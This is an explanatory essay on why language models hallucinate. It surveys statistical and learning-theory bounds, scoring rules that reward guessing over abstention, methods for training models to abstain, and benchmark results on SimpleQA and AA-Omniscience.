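The 2024 theorem leaves out prompts and the reply "I don't know", and it only covers facts without a pattern. The 2026 *Nature* paper by Kalai and colleagues fills these gaps by comparing the task of producing a valid statement with that of judging whether a given statement is valid. A model that is bad at judging validity will make errors when it produces statements.

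All plausible texts fall into a set $V$ of valid ones and a set $E$ of errors. The training text follows a distribution $p$ that gives errors zero probability, and the model has learned a distribution $\hat p$. The model's error rate is $\hat p(E)$, the probability that it generates an error.

Now set up a test. Half of the test items come from the training distribution and are valid. The other half are errors, picked uniformly at random from $E$. To make the model take the test, look up the probability it gives to each item and mark the item valid if that probability is above $1/|E|$. The share of items marked wrongly is the misclassification rate. Theorem 1 says that

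$$\text{error rate}\;\ge\;2\times\text{misclassification rate}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta .$$

The proof deals with the two kinds of wrong mark separately.

- **An error marked valid.** The model generates this text with probability above $1/|E|$. The test picks it with probability only $1/(2|E|)$, since errors make up half of the test. So each such text adds more than twice as much to the model's error rate as to its misclassification rate.
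- **A valid text marked as an error.** Take everything at or below the threshold. The training distribution puts some total probability there, all of it on valid texts, and that total is exactly twice the misclassification from this source. The model puts the same total there, give or take $\delta$. But valid texts can account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of it, since there are at most $|V|$ of them and each has probability at most $1/|E|$. The rest has to be on errors.

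Adding the two cases gives the theorem. The factor of 2 comes from the half-and-half test. The ratio $|V|/|E|$ is small when there are many ways to be wrong, as with dates. For a yes-or-no question, the ratio is so large that the theorem gives no useful bound. The paper has a separate theorem for multiple choice.

The last term measures miscalibration at a single threshold. If $T$ is the set of texts that the model rates above $1/|E|$, then $\delta=|p(T)-\hat p(T)|$, the gap between how often people write such texts and how often the model generates them. Pretraining tends to make this gap small. Its objective is the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of $-\log\hat p(x)$ over the training distribution. Suppose we multiply the model's probabilities on $T$ by a factor $s$ and rescale so that everything still sums to one. The loss changes by

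$$-p(T)\log s+\log\bigl(s\,\hat p(T)+1-\hat p(T)\bigr),$$

and the slope of this at $s=1$ is $\hat p(T)-p(T)$, which is $\delta$ up to its sign. If $\delta$ isn't zero, a small change to $s$ lowers the loss, so training hasn't finished. This holds for any model flexible enough to make such an adjustment, and it has nothing to do with transformers or with producing one word at a time.

### Working through a birthday

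Suppose that a model must give the birthday of one person who is missing from its training text. One date is right and 364 are wrong. Knowing nothing, the model gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so it marks every date as an error, including the right one. Valid items make up half of the test, so the misclassification rate is 1/2. No text is above the threshold, so $\delta=0$. The theorem then gives

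$$\text{error rate}\ge 2\times\tfrac12-\tfrac1{364}\approx 99.73\%,$$

and the true error rate of a random guess, 364/365, is also about 99.73%.

A model that always answers "I don't know" also fails to recognise the right date, so its misclassification rate is still 1/2, but it makes no errors. If people always state a date in this context, the model produces "I don't know" with probability 1 where people write it with probability 0. Its output then departs completely from the text it was meant to imitate, so $\delta=1$ and the bound falls below zero.

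Adding "I don't know" to the training text reduces false answers only in proportion to how often it appears. Suppose people who are asked for a date say "I don't know" 30% of the time and give the date otherwise. A calibrated model will then say "I don't know" 30% of the time and guess the other 70%, and nearly all of its guesses will be wrong. It has learned how often people decline to answer, but not to decline whenever it lacks the answer.

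For a whole population of such facts, Kalai and colleagues prove a version of the 2024 result that allows for prompts and abstentions. Each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and unrelated to the others. Let $sr$ be the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by the number $N$ of training examples. With probability at least 99%,

$$\text{error rate}\;\ge\; sr-\frac{2}{\min_c|E_c|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta,$$

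where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$. So if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training text, we should expect a pretrained model to be wrong on at least about 20% of birthday questions. The "about" depends on the amount of data. The table applies the formula to birthdays, with $sr=20\%$ and perfect calibration. Its last column uses the paper's matching upper bound, which shows how low a calibrated model's error rate can be made.

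| Training examples | Any calibrated model errs on at least | Some calibrated model errs on at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 19.3% | 20.0% |

These rates apply if users ask about each person in proportion to how often the training text mentions them. If users ask more about obscure people, the error rate will be higher.

### Capitals, spelling and other kinds of error

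Country capitals are as arbitrary as birthdays, since no rule would let anyone work out that Australia's capital is Canberra. But each capital appears many times in the training text, so $sr$ is zero and the theorem does not imply any errors. Pretrained models rarely get capitals wrong.

Spelling avoids this problem for a different reason. It follows recurring patterns, so the misclassification rate is low, which makes the minimum error rate low too. Arithmetic is similar, because a true statement such as 17 < 252395 follows from a rule, even if it has never appeared in print.

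Some errors arise because the model is a poor fit for the task, even though there is a pattern to learn. In a test reported in OpenAI's 2025 preprint of the *Nature* paper, DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" and answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. Models process text as tokens, here something like D, EEP, SEE and K, so they have no direct access to the individual letters. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem in writing before answering, correctly counted one D by spelling the word out, which represents the question better without adding new facts.

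Trigram models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, have a representational limit that can be calculated exactly. They predict each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence with "He", such a model uses only "out of" to choose between "her mind" and "his mind". It has to treat the two sentences alike, so if both are equally common it will be wrong at least half the time. To do better, a model would need to use more of the preceding words, since more training text wouldn't remove this limit.

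Invented references are harder to explain. Authors and publishers advertise their work, so most references appear many times across web pages, CVs and indexes. Few should appear only once, so the theorem doesn't explain why a model would invent them. Yet invented references have been among the most notorious hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala suggest that the cause is limited capacity, since a model has to store references along with everything else. If that is right, developers could reduce these errors with larger models or a database of titles, even one built entirely from the training text. The statistical argument therefore explains only part of what people call hallucination.

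Small-scale experiments on the part it does cover are encouraging. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) reports that when Miao and Kearns varied how much of the training data was new in simulations, hallucination changed as Kalai and Vempala predicted. Measuring calibration over facts is much harder for a commercial model, because each fact can be worded in countless ways and outsiders can't inspect the training text.

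### What later training can change

Theorem 1 holds for any model, but it forces errors only when $\delta$ is small. A small $\delta$ is a property of pretraining. Later training optimizes for other goals, such as answers that people rate highly, and nothing in it requires the model's output to stay in proportion to human text. Kalai and colleagues say that a finished assistant should not hallucinate and should therefore be poorly calibrated in this sense. The OpenAI preprint has a passage headed "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models", meaning models that have had only pretraining.

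A model can be poorly calibrated as measured by $\delta$, as recommended here, and still have the reliable confidence estimates it needs to decide when to abstain. This is because $\delta$ compares the model's output with what people write, not its confidence with how often it is right. The model that always answered "I don't know" about the missing birthday had the worst possible $\delta$, but it could still correctly report that any particular date had only a 1 in 365 chance.

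Breaking calibration also doesn't guarantee fewer hallucinations. A model that gives 1 January as the birthday of everyone it doesn't know about is badly miscalibrated and almost always wrong. GPT-4's loss of calibration after reinforcement learning is compatible with fewer hallucinations, but doesn't show that the model hallucinates less. OpenAI says the stages after pretraining should ideally remove these errors, and admits they haven't yet removed them all. It mainly blames tests that reward guessing, which the next section examines.

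### New statements are mostly false ones

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, ask what a model must give up to avoid hallucinating if giving up calibration isn't enough. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it outputs a statement not in its training data. In the idealised world of the 2024 paper, this rate almost completely determines whether the model hallucinates.

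One direction is immediate. All the training data is true, so any falsehood must be new, and a model that never innovates never hallucinates. For the other direction, let $K$ be the largest possible number of true statements and $|U|$ the number of statements missing from the training data. All missing statements are equally likely to be true, so each has a chance of at most $K/|U|$. It follows that, for any failure probability $\eta$ between $K/|U|$ and 1,

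$$\text{hallucination rate}\;\ge\;\text{innovation rate}\times\left(1-\frac{K}{\eta\,|U|}\right)$$

with probability at least $1-\eta$. If $K/|U|$ is one in a million and $\eta$ is 1%, at least 99.99% of the model's new output is false. A model can spread its new output over many statements, in which case most of them are false, or concentrate on a few, in which case it has almost certainly picked the wrong ones.

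Under the weaker of two sets of assumptions, Kalai and Vempala's bound faded as the training text grew, which left open the possibility that enough data would eliminate hallucination. Das and Srivastava's bound rules out that possibility because it doesn't depend on the amount of data. More data can still reduce the range of questions for which the model needs to say something new, but whenever it says something new about an arbitrary fact, it is as likely to be wrong as before.

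The result is less pessimistic than it sounds, because it assumes that a model can learn nothing about unseen statements from seen ones. A correct sum that nobody has written down and an original summary of a document would both be innovations, but the assumption fails in such cases because a model can use rules or evidence to reach a true statement. For facts without a pattern, the result implies that a model should either repeat what it has read or abstain, since "I don't know" isn't an innovation if it occurs in the training data.

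Das and Srivastava also ran an experiment in which the assumptions don't quite hold. They trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews, then measured how many of the generated texts were new and how many failed to pass as reviews. People labelled about 900 of the texts, and four language models judged them too. For every judge, the two rates rose together. But the judges assessed whether a text could be a review, not whether it was true, and models that predict a word from at most six previous words produce a lot of nonsense. Das and Srivastava say it is unclear whether the pattern extends to modern language models.

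### Producing valid text without knowing all the rules

In a separate line of theory that doesn't use probabilities, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) ask whether a learner that sees only valid examples can ever stop making errors. Their paper, *Language Generation in the Limit*, describes this as a game. A "language" is any infinite set of strings, such as all grammatical sentences or all true statements. An adversary secretly picks one language from a list that both players know and reveals its strings one at a time, so that every string eventually appears. After each one, the learner must output a string that the adversary hasn't revealed. Nobody tells the learner whether its output was valid. It succeeds if, after some finite number of steps, all of its outputs are valid.

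For comparison, Mark Gold's older version of the game requires the learner to name the language. Gold and Dana Angluin showed that this is impossible for most interesting lists. (In the previous section, a learner could find the truth on a list, but it saw questions with their answers, and an answer can rule out a wrong candidate. A valid string never rules out a candidate that is too large.)

A small example based on their proof shows the difference. The list contains the set of all integers and, for every integer $a$, the set of integers from $a$ upwards. Suppose the learner has seen −5 to 20. To name the language, it must choose between "everything from −5 upwards" and "all integers". The adversary continues with 21, 22, 23 and so on until the learner settles on "from −5 upwards", which it must eventually do because that could be the answer. Then the adversary reveals −6 and repeats the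 process. The learner never stops changing its answer, and the language is all integers.

But a learner that only has to produce a valid new number can add one to the largest number so far and never be wrong. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that some algorithm succeeds at generation for every countable list, meaning one that can be numbered first, second, third and so on. So a lack of negative examples doesn't by itself make errors unavoidable.

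The safe learner succeeds but ignores every negative number. Kleinberg and Mullainathan noticed the same limitation in their general algorithm. At first the algorithm considers languages that are too large and produces invalid strings, which resemble hallucinations. Later it restricts itself to ever smaller parts of the true language. They asked whether a learner could avoid errors and still produce the full range of valid strings.

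### Breadth and errors

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, show that a generator usually can't both have breadth and avoid invalid strings. A generator has breadth if, given enough examples, it can produce every valid string it hasn't already seen. The result holds for any list of candidate languages where identifying the correct one from examples is impossible, and for a large class of generators that includes all those that produce text one token at a time.

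Their proof shows that a perfect generator could be used to solve Gold's problem. Such a generator can produce every valid string and no others, so we can test whether a string is valid by checking whether the generator can output it. A program can always do this check for a token-by-token generator. We could then compare the results with the languages on the list and eventually identify the right one, which Gold and Angluin proved impossible. In the integer example, a generator with breadth would have to decide whether −6 is allowed, and it faces the same problem as before.

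Kalavasis and colleagues find that even generators allowed to leave out any finite number of valid strings fail on the same lists, provided that they eventually settle on a fixed range of outputs. Later work they cite extended the main result beyond token-by-token generators. But if breadth isn't required, the probability of failure can fall exponentially as the number of examples grows.

Like the diagonal argument, this theorem sets no minimum error rate. It counts every output a generator could produce, however unlikely. Ordinary language models give nearly every string at least a tiny probability, so they all hallucinate by this standard.

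In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) let the learner keep making errors forever, as long as the long-run share of steps with an error stays within a limit $\beta$. This doesn't change whether the learner can succeed on countable collections, because there it can already stop making errors altogether. The new results concern collections too large to put in a numbered list.

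Their first example is a tree in which every node has two branches. A node at depth $d$ holds $d$ strings, and each language consists of all the strings along one endless path from the root. Once the adversary reveals a string from a node, the learner knows that the node's other strings are valid and can output them. It has to guess only when it has run out of strings at that node and doesn't know which branch comes next, and the adversary can make each of these guesses wrong. After 100 nodes, the learner has made 100 errors in 5,050 steps, or 2%. After 1,000 nodes, it has made 1,000 errors in 500,500 steps, or 0.2%, so the error rate falls towards zero even though the learner keeps making errors forever.

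Each new branch is like a birthday the learner has not seen, because nothing earlier in the path predicts it. Unlike a birthday, though, one revealed string makes many others safe, so arbitrary facts become a shrinking share of what the learner has to output.

On other collections, a learner cannot avoid errors. For every $\beta$ above 0 and up to 1, Panigrahi and colleagues construct a collection on which the lowest error rate a learner can achieve is $\beta$. At the extreme, if the language may be any infinite set of whole numbers, the adversary can make every output wrong by always revealing a number larger than any mentioned so far.

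Panigrahi and colleagues also add breadth, measured as the share of the language that the learner eventually produces. The best possible guarantee is one half, since the learner can't reuse the adversary's strings. For any breadth $\alpha$ up to one half and any positive error rate $\beta$, they construct a collection on which a learner can achieve both, but can't lower its error rate by giving up breadth or increase its breadth by making more errors. Errors and breadth therefore needn't trade off smoothly. These collections are artificial, so we can't use them to estimate a chatbot's error rate.

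Training data that also included invalid strings, labelled as such, would remove the conflict. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that a learner given such data can achieve breadth without errors on every countable list. In the integer example, if the true language starts at −5, the label "−6 is invalid" rules out "all integers". The researchers see this result as a theoretical reason for training on human feedback, which labels some of a model's outputs as wrong. Das and Srivastava likewise suggest that feedback could reduce hallucination while still letting a model produce new statements.

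How much a model can learn from feedback depends on the kind of fact. Correcting a misspelling or a faulty sum can teach it a pattern that applies to many other cases. But telling it that somebody's birthday isn't 3 July rules out only one date in 365 and doesn't help with anybody else's birthday. For facts like that, the most useful thing feedback can teach is when to answer "I don't know".

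## Can models learn to abstain when they do not know?

OpenAI's argument that hallucination is avoidable depends on abstention. It expects that accuracy will never reach 100%, however large models become and however well they search, because some real questions have no answer that anyone could find. A model that answers every question will therefore always make some errors.

It is easy to make a model say "I don't know", but hard to make it do so on the questions it would get wrong and no others. OpenAI thinks this can take less ability than answering does. A small model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori, whereas a model that knows some has to judge whether it knows enough. The impossibility proofs don't rule this out for ordinary facts, since Imamura's limit on how much a never-wrong program can answer applies to certain infinite sets of mathematical questions. Models still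 guess, and OpenAI attributes much of this to how developers test them.

### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know". Under that rule, a random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while abstaining always earns zero. Kalai and colleagues prove that for any question marked this way, some answer has a higher expected score than abstaining. If there are finitely many possible answers and one of them is right, at least one must have some chance of being right, whatever the model's beliefs.

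Developers use test scores to choose their training data, methods and designs. A change that makes a model more cautious tends to lower its accuracy score, so a developer who relies on that score will drop the change.

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential tests from popular leaderboards and found only one, WildBench, that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. In WildBench, other language models mark replies to real user chats out of 10. A reply that doesn't help the user in a meaningful way gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. So even on this test, "I don't know" could score lower than a hallucinated answer. SWE-bench, a widely used programming test, gives zero both to a faulty fix and to an admission that the model couldn't find one.

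Specialised hallucination tests exist, but OpenAI doubts that they can outweigh hundreds of tests that measure only accuracy. It wants the main tests to be scored differently instead.

The argument explains why a developer would have little reason to train a model to abstain, but not how much of today's hallucination comes from test scores. Developers can also resist the incentive. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it abstained often and was therefore slightly less accurate than o4-mini on SimpleQA.

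### How confident a model should be before it answers

The usual remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $L$ points. If the model has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score from answering is

$$p\cdot 1-(1-p)\,L .$$

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero. Rearranging gives $p(1+L)>L$, or

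$$p>t,\qquad t=\frac{L}{1+L}.$$

The number $t$ is the correctness threshold. The table shows how $t$ rises with the penalty, and a model's expected score for answering at three levels of confidence.

| Penalty $L$ | Threshold $t$ | Expected score if 60% likely to be right | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
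| 9 | 90% | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

A test can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving 1 point for a correct answer, $t$ points for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. Subtracting $t$ from each score and dividing by $1-t$ gives 1, 0 and $-L$, where $L = t/(1-t)$. A student who gets 75% credit for leaving a question blank should therefore answer only when more than 75% sure, as if the test deducted 3 points for a wrong answer.

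The formula helps only if the model's confidence is reliable. If a model assigns 90% confidence to an answer that has a 60% chance of being right, it will answer despite a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer, and lose 0.6 points on average.

No single value of $L$ suits every use. Anthropic has reported a "net score" with $L=1$, which makes guessing worthwhile above 50% confidence. Kalai and colleagues consider that better than the usual threshold of zero, but not right everywhere. They propose stating the marking rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. The model can then guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. With a closed rubric, the model has to answer without knowing how its answer will be marked.

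### Four models with stated and unstated penalties

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 to see how these rules would affect a developer's choices. They gave each model all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, one of which asks when Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president.

One experiment compared models' plain answers with a simple consistency check. The model answers the question twice, independently, and then judges whether its answers agree. If they do, the procedure returns the first answer. Otherwise it returns "I don't know". The check works when guesses vary from one attempt to the next, as when DeepSeek gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai.

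The table gives the results with a closed rubric. The paper reports average scores at penalties of 0 and 1, and the difference between those scores is the error rate.

| Model | Correct, plain | Wrong, plain | Correct, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

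The check would lower every model's score on an accuracy leaderboard. But for GPT-5 it removed 30 wrong answers per 100 questions and lost 7 correct ones, so it is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about a quarter as much harm as a correct answer does good. For Gemini 3 Pro, where the check removed the fewest wrong answers for each correct answer lost, that threshold is about half.

Checking for disagreement still missed about a third of the errors made by Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok, and about two-thirds of Claude's. In those cases the model either gave the same wrong answer twice or failed to detect that its answers differed. Claude abstained on about a third of the questions without the check, which may have left fewer unstable guesses for the check to catch.

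Next, Kalai and colleagues stated the marking rule in each question. Telling the models about a penalty of 1 raised every model's score, even without the check. GPT-5 rose from 0.05 to 0.18 points per question and Grok 4 from 0.02 to 0.22. Adding the check raised GPT-5 to 0.30 and Grok 4 to 0.26. When the marking rule was stated, the check improved all four models' scores at every penalty tested, including zero.

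Part of that result follows from the design. At zero penalty, abstaining can't help, so Kalai and colleagues switched to a procedure that picks the better of the two answers, which raised accuracy by one or two points. With a penalty of 1, the check also improved scores under the closed rubric, where the question didn't mention the penalty, and Gemini's score rose from 0.43 to 0.52. It is therefore the penalty that rewards caution, and stating it lets one model adapt to tests with different penalties.

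At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have beaten them. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that a model gave fewer than three correct answers for every wrong one, so fewer than 75% of its answers were right, even though abstaining earned 75% credit. In all but one case, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but they didn't abstain enough.

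### Training a model to abstain

How often a model abstains can vary separately from how much it knows. Kalai and colleagues gave two smaller OpenAI models the same questions. With no scoring rule, GPT-5-mini abstained on 63.2% and o4-mini on 2.6%. When told that only correct answers would earn credit, both answered nearly every question, and they got 21.8% and 20.2% right, respectively. The models could recall about the same number of facts, so o4-mini abstained less because it was much readier to guess.

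GPT-5-mini was also fairly good at choosing when to abstain. Without a marking rule, 43% of the answers it gave were right. When told to guess, it gave about 62 more answers per 100 questions, and only about 6 of those were right. The model must therefore have had some usable signal of what it didn't know, but the signal was far from perfect, since more than half of its voluntary answers were wrong.

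Reinforcement learning can, in principle, strengthen the link between that signal and the decision to abstain. The model produces several replies to each training question, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. The marking rule above can serve as the reward, with 1 for a correct answer, $t$ for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer.

Suppose $t$ is 0.5 and the model guesses correctly 80% of the time on one question and 20% on another. Guessing earns 0.8 on average on the easier question, so training makes the model more likely to answer it. On the harder question, guessing earns 0.2 on average and abstaining earns 0.5, so training makes "I don't know" more likely. If the reward counted only accuracy, abstaining would earn nothing and training would encourage guessing on both.

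A model trained to abstain has to apply what it learned to questions outside the training set. It can do so only if something inside the model distinguishes questions it can answer correctly from those it can't, such as how evenly its probabilities are spread over the possible answers. If the model is as confident in its false answers as in its true ones, rewarding abstention will not teach it which new questions to decline.

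The size of the reward for abstaining matters too. A model that can correctly answer 30% of the training questions earns 0.3 on average by answering everything, but 0.5 by always abstaining. If it can't yet tell its right answers from its wrong ones, training will push it towards abstaining on everything. A developer could avoid this by starting with a lower reward for abstaining or including more questions that the model can answer.

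Another approach is to have the model give its answer together with a probability $q$ that the answer is right, and to penalise the squared difference between $q$ and the outcome. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed this score for weather forecasts in 1950. If the true chance of being right is $p$, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2 .$$

The slope of the penalty with respect to $q$ is $2(q-p)$, so the penalty is smallest when $q=p$. If a model is right 70% of the time on some kind of question, any stated confidence above or below 70% results in a larger penalty.

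Rewarding calibrated confidence isn't enough by itself, since a model could earn the full reward by always giving wrong answers with 0% confidence. Adding 1 point for a correct answer fixes this. When the model's stated confidence $q$ equals its probability $p$ of being correct, the expected squared penalty is $p(1-p)$, so the expected reward is $p-p(1-p)=p^2$. This grows with $p$, so the model still does best by giving its most likely answer.

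Training a model to state probabilities lets someone else choose the threshold later. A system could show an answer with a stated confidence of 80% when the penalty for a wrong answer is 3, and withhold it when the penalty is 9. With a fixed reward for abstaining, the developer chooses one threshold during training. Kalai and colleagues add that withholding a low-confidence answer may be better than showing it with a warning, because some users ignore warnings.

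### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a test that takes abstention into account. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, science and the humanities. A software agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed ambiguous or overly easy ones. One question is which JavaScript error results from using the delete operator on "super.prop".

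The models answer from memory, without search or documents. The prompt tells them to answer only if confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. Another language model marks each reply. For a question on the heating value of coal coke, where the correct answer is 24.8, it would mark "24.8" as correct, "25" as partially correct, "28.0" as incorrect, and "I'm not certain" as not attempted.

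With $c$ correct, $p$ partially correct and $i$ incorrect answers and $a$ abstentions, the main score is

$$\text{net score}=100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}.$$

This is the penalty rule with $L=1$, on a scale from −100 to 100. The test also reports a hallucination rate:

$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{i}{p+i+a}.$$

The hallucination rate covers only the questions the model did not answer correctly, so multiplying it by the share of such questions gives the error rate across all questions. The table shows this calculation for several models on the original version. The figures come from Jackson and colleagues, except those for the two Fable models, which come from an article by Artificial Analysis (2026).

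| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.4% | 63.6% | 22% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.2% | 72.6% | 24% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku and Claude Fable 5 answered the same share of questions wrong, although Fable's hallucination rate was more than twice as high. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly. Fable answered far more questions correctly, but it answered most of the rest wrong instead of abstaining. A user who wants to know how many wrong answers to expect needs the error rate, which is the share of all questions answered wrong.

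When Artificial Analysis launched the test in 2025, the best of 36 models, Claude 4.1 Opus, had a net score of 4.8. Only three models scored above zero, so a program that always abstained would have scored zero and come fourth. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the same version of the test with a score of 44, according to Artificial Analysis.

Astra's improvement came from both greater knowledge and less guessing. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that at maximum effort, the setting that allows the most reasoning, Astra's hallucination rate was 51%, compared with 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Whatever the exact accuracy, those figures imply that the error rate fell by more than two-fifths. So a developer can reduce guessing without giving up correct answers, at least when the new model also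 has more knowledge.

In October 2026 the company replaced this version with v1.1, which has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company dropped questions that most models could already answer, removed the 600 it had published, corrected others and added new ones. Most models score lower on v1.1, and scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable.

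The top score in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is 67, for Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort. It answered 79% of the questions correctly and about 12% incorrectly, and gave a partial answer or abstained on the remaining 9%. Its hallucination rate was therefore roughly 57%, meaning that it gave a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it didn't answer correctly.

By contrast, Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of 4%, level with the lowest in the test, so it was wrong on at most about 4 questions in 100, or about 2 if it answered half of them correctly. A leading developer can therefore train a model that almost always abstains when it lacks the answer, and Fable 5.2's remaining guesses can't be explained by a limit shared by all language models.

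A low hallucination rate doesn't show that a model has broad knowledge, however. In September, the lowest rate on the original version was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set in training) and is tiny by current standards. This fits OpenAI's point that it may be easier for a small model to recognize questions it can't answer, but a model could get the same result by declining almost every question.

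The rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 79 questions right, gets 12 wrong and abstains on 9. Its hallucination rate is 12/21, or 57%. If it then learns the answer to one of the 9, it still gets 12 wrong, but the rate rises to 12/20, or 60%.

This affects the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a leaderboard that developers follow. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the index, and 1 minus the hallucination rate counts for another 5%. In the example, the newly learned answer raises the index by 0.10 points through accuracy but lowers it by 0.14 through the hallucination rate, so the model scores slightly lower even though it knows more. Using the error rate instead of the hallucination rate would avoid this.

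Including abstention in a main index is still a step toward what Kalai and colleagues recommended. But another tenth of the index comes from HLE-Diamond, a revised version of a difficult test called Humanity's Last Exam, and HLE-Diamond is scored only on whether answers are correct.

### What abstention costs

Any method of making a model more cautious risks losing some correct answers. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 37% of the SimpleQA questions correctly when the prompt contained no marking rule, and 46% when the prompt included a rule that there was no penalty for wrong answers. Its usual caution therefore lost it about 9 correct answers per 100 questions. GPT-5-mini lost about 6 by abstaining but avoided about 56 wrong ones, which is a worthwhile tradeoff for almost any use.

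At other times, a model that answers more questions adds about as many wrong answers as correct ones. Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions on the original AA-Omniscience, and Artificial Analysis found that its higher accuracy and higher hallucination rate cancelled out in the net score. By calculation from the table above, Fable 5.1 gave about 1.8 more correct answers per 100 questions than Fable 5, and about 1.8 more wrong ones. This is an improvement only for uses where a wrong answer does less harm than a correct one does good.

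The same reasoning applies when choosing between a knowledgeable model that guesses and a cautious one that doesn't. The next table compares Fable 5.2's approximate results on v1.1 with those of a hypothetical model that gets 50 questions in 100 right and 2 wrong, which is roughly what we would expect from Gemini 4 Argon if it answered half the questions correctly.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Fable 5.2 (79 right, 12 wrong) | Cautious model (50 right, 2 wrong) | Always abstains |
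|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79 | 50 | 0 |
| 1 | 67 | 48 | 0 |
| 3 | 43 | 44 | 0 |
| 9 | −29 | 32 | 0 |

Fable 5.2 is clearly better when the penalty for errors is low, and the two models are about equal at a penalty of 3. At a penalty of 9, using all of Fable's answers is worse than having no answers. A hospital or a law firm therefore can't use a leaderboard with $L=1$ to choose a model. The comparison is a little unfair to Fable, since it wasn't told about these penalties and might have abstained more if it had been, as the models in the SimpleQA experiment did.

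The cautious model also leaves 48 questions unanswered. Somebody may still need those answers, and looking them up elsewhere takes time. The penalty formula leaves out that time because it scores an abstention as zero. If an unanswered question causes serious delay, the right threshold is lower.

### From test questions to ordinary use

People seldom tell a chatbot how sure it should be before answering. AA-Omniscience does, so its results may overstate how cautious models are in ordinary use if they become cautious only when told to. Kim and colleagues found that a single instruction inviting "I don't know" greatly reduced confident errors in two smaller models, which suggests that wording can matter as much as the choice of model. Kalai and colleagues accept that closed rubrics are closer to ordinary use because people seldom give such instructions. In their experiment with no marking rule,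 the four leading models got 28% to 47% of the SimpleQA questions wrong.

Those figures don't measure the error rate in everyday conversation either, because SimpleQA asks about obscure facts and Artificial Analysis selects questions that strong models find difficult. People who ask easier questions, such as what the capital of Australia is, will see far fewer errors. The tests are better for comparing models than for predicting how often a particular user will encounter a hallucination.

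Gains may also fail to carry over because models have memorised test questions. On v1.1, Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' scores on the published and unpublished questions and found a correlation of 0.991, with an average difference of 0.2 points. Publishing some of the questions had apparently not inflated scores by the October launch, although models trained since then have had more opportunity to learn them.

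Small differences in how researchers run a test can also change the results. When Kalai and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA through an outside service with default settings, it got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, compared with the 22% and 26% that OpenAI had published. The model abstained often in both sets of results, but a difference of 5 or 6 points is as large as many of the improvements companies announce between models.

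Developers' own hallucination figures can be much lower than those from AA-Omniscience. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) compared archived copies of the launch post for GPT-6 Astra. Early copies listed hallucination rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. By that evening, the post listed 2% and 9.4%, which increased Astra's reported improvement over Sol from about threefold to almost fivefold. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of how the available models perform.

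On AA-Omniscience, the rates for the same two models were 51% and 92%. Astra did better on both measures, so the improvement is probably real. But seeing only the 2% or only the 51% could lead readers to expect very different numbers of errors, and neither figure means much without the questions, instructions and denominator behind it.

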